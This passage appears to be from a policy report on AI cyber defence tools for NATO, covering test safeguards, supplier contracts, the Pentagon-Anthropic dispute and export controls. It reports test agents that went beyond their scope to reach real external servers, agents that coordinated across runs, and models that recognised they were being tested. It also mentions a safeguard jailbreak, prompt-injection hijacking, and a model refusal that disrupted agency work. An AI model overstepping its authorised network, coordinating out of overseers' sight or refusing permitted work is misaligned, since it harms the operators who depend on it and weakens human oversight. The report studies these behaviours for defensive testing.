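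These agents were attacking a network under conditions that ordinary customers do not get, so the figures do not predict how often a defensive tool would misbehave. The causes of the agents' behaviour are more relevant. Nobody told them to deceive anyone, but they kept looking for ways to complete a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the intended solution seem impossible. A containment agent ordered to stop an intruder might similarly try to reach the attacker's server in another country if it could not stop the intruder inside the network. Testers should include that situation and count every attempt.

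AISI found the problem only because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they happen, control network access more tightly and require a reason for allowing any internet access. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended.

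A test can go wrong in this way even when the agent has no permission to reach the internet. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in cyber tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned its records, reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Before each test, an engineer should try to reach an outside address from the practice network instead of relying on the agent's instructions. For a military owner, a test agent that reaches a foreign server raises the same questions of authority as a real operation.

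The agents in AISI's test also affected one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, which weakens any calculation based on the number of runs. Testers should reset the network between trials and close off any place where one agent could leave something for the next.

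In October, AISI followed up by investigating why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, according to its *Blog*. When AISI replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. An instruction in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a technical barrier. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also included more frequent statements that they were being tested.

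That makes good test results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in service. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for the wider problem of checking whether a system reliably follows its intended goals. An owner can more simply compare the tool's behaviour in service with its test results. In the worked example, the test supported a rate of wrong isolations below about 4 per cent among odd but harmless events. If the rate on the live network were 10 per cent, either the practice network was a poor copy or the tool had behaved differently during the test. The owner should then suspend the tool's permission to isolate machines until the testers know which.

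## Buying AI from private companies

A buyer can test an AI tool thoroughly, but a private company usually owns the model inside it. The company decides when to replace the model, which requests it refuses and what customers may use it for. The company's own government can also order it to stop serving customers abroad. A headquarters that has promised to follow NATO's Principles of Responsible Use therefore has to agree with its supplier on how to keep part of that promise.

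### What NATO and the EU get from OpenAI

OpenAI announced at a NATO technology conference in Izmir on 17 November 2026 that it was working with NCIA to give the alliance's core institutions access to its cybersecurity models. The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity* describes this as a deal for access to Daybreak, the programme OpenAI reserves for defenders it has vetted. The work covers reviewing code, investigating suspicious activity, and finding and fixing flaws.

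NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to Help Net Security. That total includes both the text the models read and the text they write, and an agent often rereads the same material at each step. If an agent reread a 100,000-token program at each of 50 steps in a review, it would use 5 million tokens, so 300 billion tokens would cover 60,000 such reviews. The total reflects heavy use of the models but doesn't measure how much safer NATO's networks have become. Dylan Browne, the head of NCIA, said that NATO would study its token use to control costs and "evaluate competing solutions".

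OpenAI called itself "fully committed" to NATO's principles for responsible AI, Yeni Şafak reported. The announcement mentioned human oversight for the Crossed Swords exercise, but press reports describe no such arrangement for NATO's live networks. They also give no price, duration or list of actions the models may not take. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the commitment is a term of the contract or only a public statement. A supplier also cannot fulfil some of the principles, since only NATO can name the officer accountable when an account is blocked.

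In the EU, OpenAI has made separate arrangements with ENISA and national agencies. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions among the partners the company signed up for cyber access in about a month. The French partner is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. ENISA and CERT-EU used several companies' frontier models to review 27 software projects, so they have some basis for comparing suppliers.

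### OpenAI's rules beside NATO's

OpenAI published its own principles for national security work in July 2026. They mostly list uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement (including decisions to use force), and uses that evade the law or oversight. NATO's six principles describe qualities that every AI system should have and do not name any forbidden use.

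Both organisations rely on the word "appropriate", but OpenAI explains it more fully. Human judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and OpenAI warns that reviewers may defer to the system, lack time to assess its output or be unable to intervene. OpenAI does not require a person to decide on every action, provided that people make informed decisions beforehand about the conditions, duration and area of use. The passage is about force, but the arrangement it describes closely resembles pre-authorisation in cyber defence.

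OpenAI's rules would still leave most containment decisions to the buyer. They prohibit systems that decide, without human judgement, matters directly affecting a particular person, such as their legal rights, freedom, physical safety or use of essential services. Blocking an officer's email for an hour probably falls outside the rule. Isolating a server that feeds the drone defences could lead to deaths, but nobody could identify the victims beforehand, so the rule might not cover that either. OpenAI also declines to draw a general line between offensive and defensive operations, so NATO has to draw that line itself.

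If a partner repeatedly acts against the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership, a sanction that NATO's public texts lack. This makes the rules more credible, but it also lets a private company withdraw a tool that a headquarters depends on. OpenAI expects a body of "case law" to make the rules clearer and promises to share those precedents within the company. It makes no similar promise to customers, who could be subject to interpretations they have never read.

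The strength of a contractual limit depends on its wording. OpenAI's contract with the US Department of Defense allows use for "all lawful purposes". The weapons clause that OpenAI has published bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could loosen that limit without amending the contract. OpenAI's technical controls are harder for the department to change, because OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, keeps full discretion over its safety systems and involves its own security-cleared staff. Accepting such terms makes the limits harder to loosen but makes a military customer more dependent on the company.

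### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, stopped being a Pentagon supplier in 2026 after a dispute over two contractual limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Neither ban concerned network defence, and Anthropic's terms for defence partners already allowed offensive cyber operations.

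Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either exclude the company as a danger to national security, labelling it a "supply chain risk", or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

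Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments that relied on them up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

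The courts disagreed:

- On 27 August, the Californian judge ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for public criticism, and that the first law concerned sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its models, or alter or shut them down once installed.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

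The Washington ruling rested partly on an incident in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if a model refused during an operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable without any proof of bad intent, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The Californian judge gave much less weight to what appears to be the same incident, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Both judgements suggest that cyber defence buyers should test for refusals on the exact version that will go into service.

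The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a spokesperson cited in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

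Neither side has softened its public position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the Californian court's account.

American procurement law does not bind NATO, but the ruling could affect NATO's suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that US government contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption. A company that sells the same security product to the Pentagon and to NCIA might replace the model for both customers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the government could use the same power against other American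 suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A supplier may therefore be reluctant to offer NATO strict limits on use when its largest customer has punished a company for setting them.

### Who can cut off access

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off a commercial model worldwide within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control order that arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day.

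The government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that keep Fable's public version from offering the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The warning came from Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

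An order based on nationality would be particularly awkward for NATO, whose headquarters staff come from 32 countries. If the headquarters in the earlier example had relied on Mythos to sort alerts, it would have needed 54 extra analyst shifts over those 18 days, assuming its own detector still worked.

A second American supplier would not necessarily have helped. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The two companies had different models and rules, but both restricted access because of the same government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

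European Allies were already frustrated when their leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that EU institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos, while only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate it at first. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threat. Stanciuc expected the summit to say almost nothing about access in public, and the declaration's only relevant text is its short clause on adopting powerful models.

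The two episodes differ in how much warning customers received. Mythos and Fable users lost a cloud service in one evening. The Pentagon had a copy of Claude on systems that Anthropic could not reach, and gave itself six months to remove it. An installed copy gives the buyer time, but it does not protect the buyer from every order, since the supplier might have to stop supporting it.

### Choosing between suppliers

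Supplier choice starts with capability, which for cyber work depends on what the supplier permits the buyer to do as well as on the model. CyberScoop reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of requests and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent. A defender who fails the supplier's vetting may therefore get a far less useful product than the benchmark scores suggest. OpenAI warns, however, that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misalignment.

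| Option | Capability | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American frontier supplier | Usually the highest | Pay by use | The supplier or Washington can end access quickly |
| Several American suppliers | High, and the models can check each other | More contracts and more testing | Washington can restrict them all |
| A European supplier | The buyer's own tests have to establish it | Pay by use or by licence | A European government holds the power to restrict exports |
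| An open-weight model on NATO's machines | Usually behind the best closed models | Hardware and staff | Nobody can withdraw it, but the buyer must supply the safeguards |
| A closed model on NATO's machines | Close to the best at first, then dated | Licence, hardware and staff | The supplier can refuse the next version |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have weaknesses that a buyer must test for. In *LogJack*, for example, hidden instructions hijacked the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B about ten times as often as the closed Claude Opus 4.6. Newer open-weight models may do better, but many of the strongest come from Chinese companies. A NATO security officer would find those hard to accept because tests can miss a backdoor.

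NATO has not published what it pays, so a cost comparison needs assumed prices. At $1 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens a month would cost $3.6 million a year, and at $5 they would cost $18 million. To process the same amount itself, NATO would need to handle about 116,000 tokens a second on average. If one server handled 10,000 tokens a second and the busiest periods were three times the average, NATO would need 35 servers. At $400,000 each, they would cost $14 million, or $3.5 million a year over four years, before electricity and staff. At $1 per million tokens, buying from a company is probably cheaper.

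Subsidies can distort this comparison. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. A ministry that builds its procedures around a subsidised price should work out whether it could pay the full price.

Alert triage needs far less computing power. If a model used 50,000 tokens to investigate each of the 110 daily alerts in the earlier example, it would need 5.5 million tokens a day, less than a thousandth of NATO's reported peak use. One server could easily handle even the 1,010 alerts that the fixed rules produce. NATO could therefore rent frontier models to review software, which can usually wait 18 days, and run a model on its own machines for triage, which is urgent. The local model might be weaker, but NATO would not lose access to it during an attack because of an order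 from Washington.

### Contract terms for a cyber defence tool

Earlier sections explained why a contract should specify which accounts a tool may block and how quickly analysts can reverse a block. The supplier disputes of 2026 suggest further terms:

- **Permitted uses and exceptions.** The contract should list both before the tool goes live. Michael told the Californian court that Anthropic had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Nobody has time for that call when an intruder reaches a second machine in ten minutes.
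- **Limits on autonomous action.** The buyer should write them, for example "ten laptops an hour", and enforce them with its own separate program. The supplier should have no right to widen them through an update. This is the most direct way to apply NATO's governability principle.
- **Refusals.** The supplier should disclose which kinds of request the model refuses and correct mistaken refusals within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.
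- **Logs.** The buyer should hold the full log for at least a year, and the contract should state what the supplier keeps. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable, which could leave details of a military intrusion on a company's servers.
- **Model changes.** The buyer needs 30 days' notice, a description of what changed, and use of the old version until the new one passes its tests. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it, so this is a realistic demand.
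- **Audit rights.** Auditors should be able to see test results and the history of updates, and to question the supplier's engineers. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* argues that small teams with "paper-era methods" can hardly review systems that work at machine speed, so auditors also need logs that software can search.
- **Fixed rules.** The contract should name the dated version of the supplier's usage policy that applies, so that later changes need the buyer's consent.
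- **Continuity.** A supplier can promise six months' notice of its own decision to leave, but it cannot promise to disobey its government. The buyer should therefore require a working copy on its own machines before a crisis, with the right to keep using it, and prompt notice of any order that the supplier may lawfully disclose.

A small ministry may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms. NCIA could negotiate a common set for the Allies, so that a supplier's NATO customers all ask for the same terms.

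### Whether a supplier should set military rules

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Despite its tone, the objection is serious, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a company can change its policy for commercial reasons or after a sale. The suppliers accept much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and OpenAI wants the democratic process to settle the most consequential questions.

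The disagreement is about what should happen where that process has produced no rule. An "all lawful uses" clause permits anything that legislators have not yet considered, which includes a great deal of automated cyber defence. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace, the EU's AI Act excludes military use, and NATO's principles list no prohibited uses. A supplier's terms may therefore contain the only specific limit that applies.

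Some of the limits that companies set on their models are closer to engineering than to policy. A developer may know better than a general where its model fails, and it can set limits on that basis without claiming to run military operations, just as a crane's manufacturer sets a maximum load. Anthropic's case against using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons was partly an engineering argument, and it is compatible with NATO's demand for well-defined use cases. Its limit on surveillance depended more on a view about law and democracy, and a company has no special authority on those subjects.

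The limits that suppliers set on the use of their AI are also easily removed. Anthropic's were purely contractual, so the company could neither detect nor prevent a breach, and the Pentagon removed them by changing suppliers. NATO would get more lasting protection by writing its own limits into every contract. For example, a clause barring AI tools from acting outside the authorised network would apply equally to products from OpenAI or a European competitor, and to an open-weight model with no supplier to object to how it is used.
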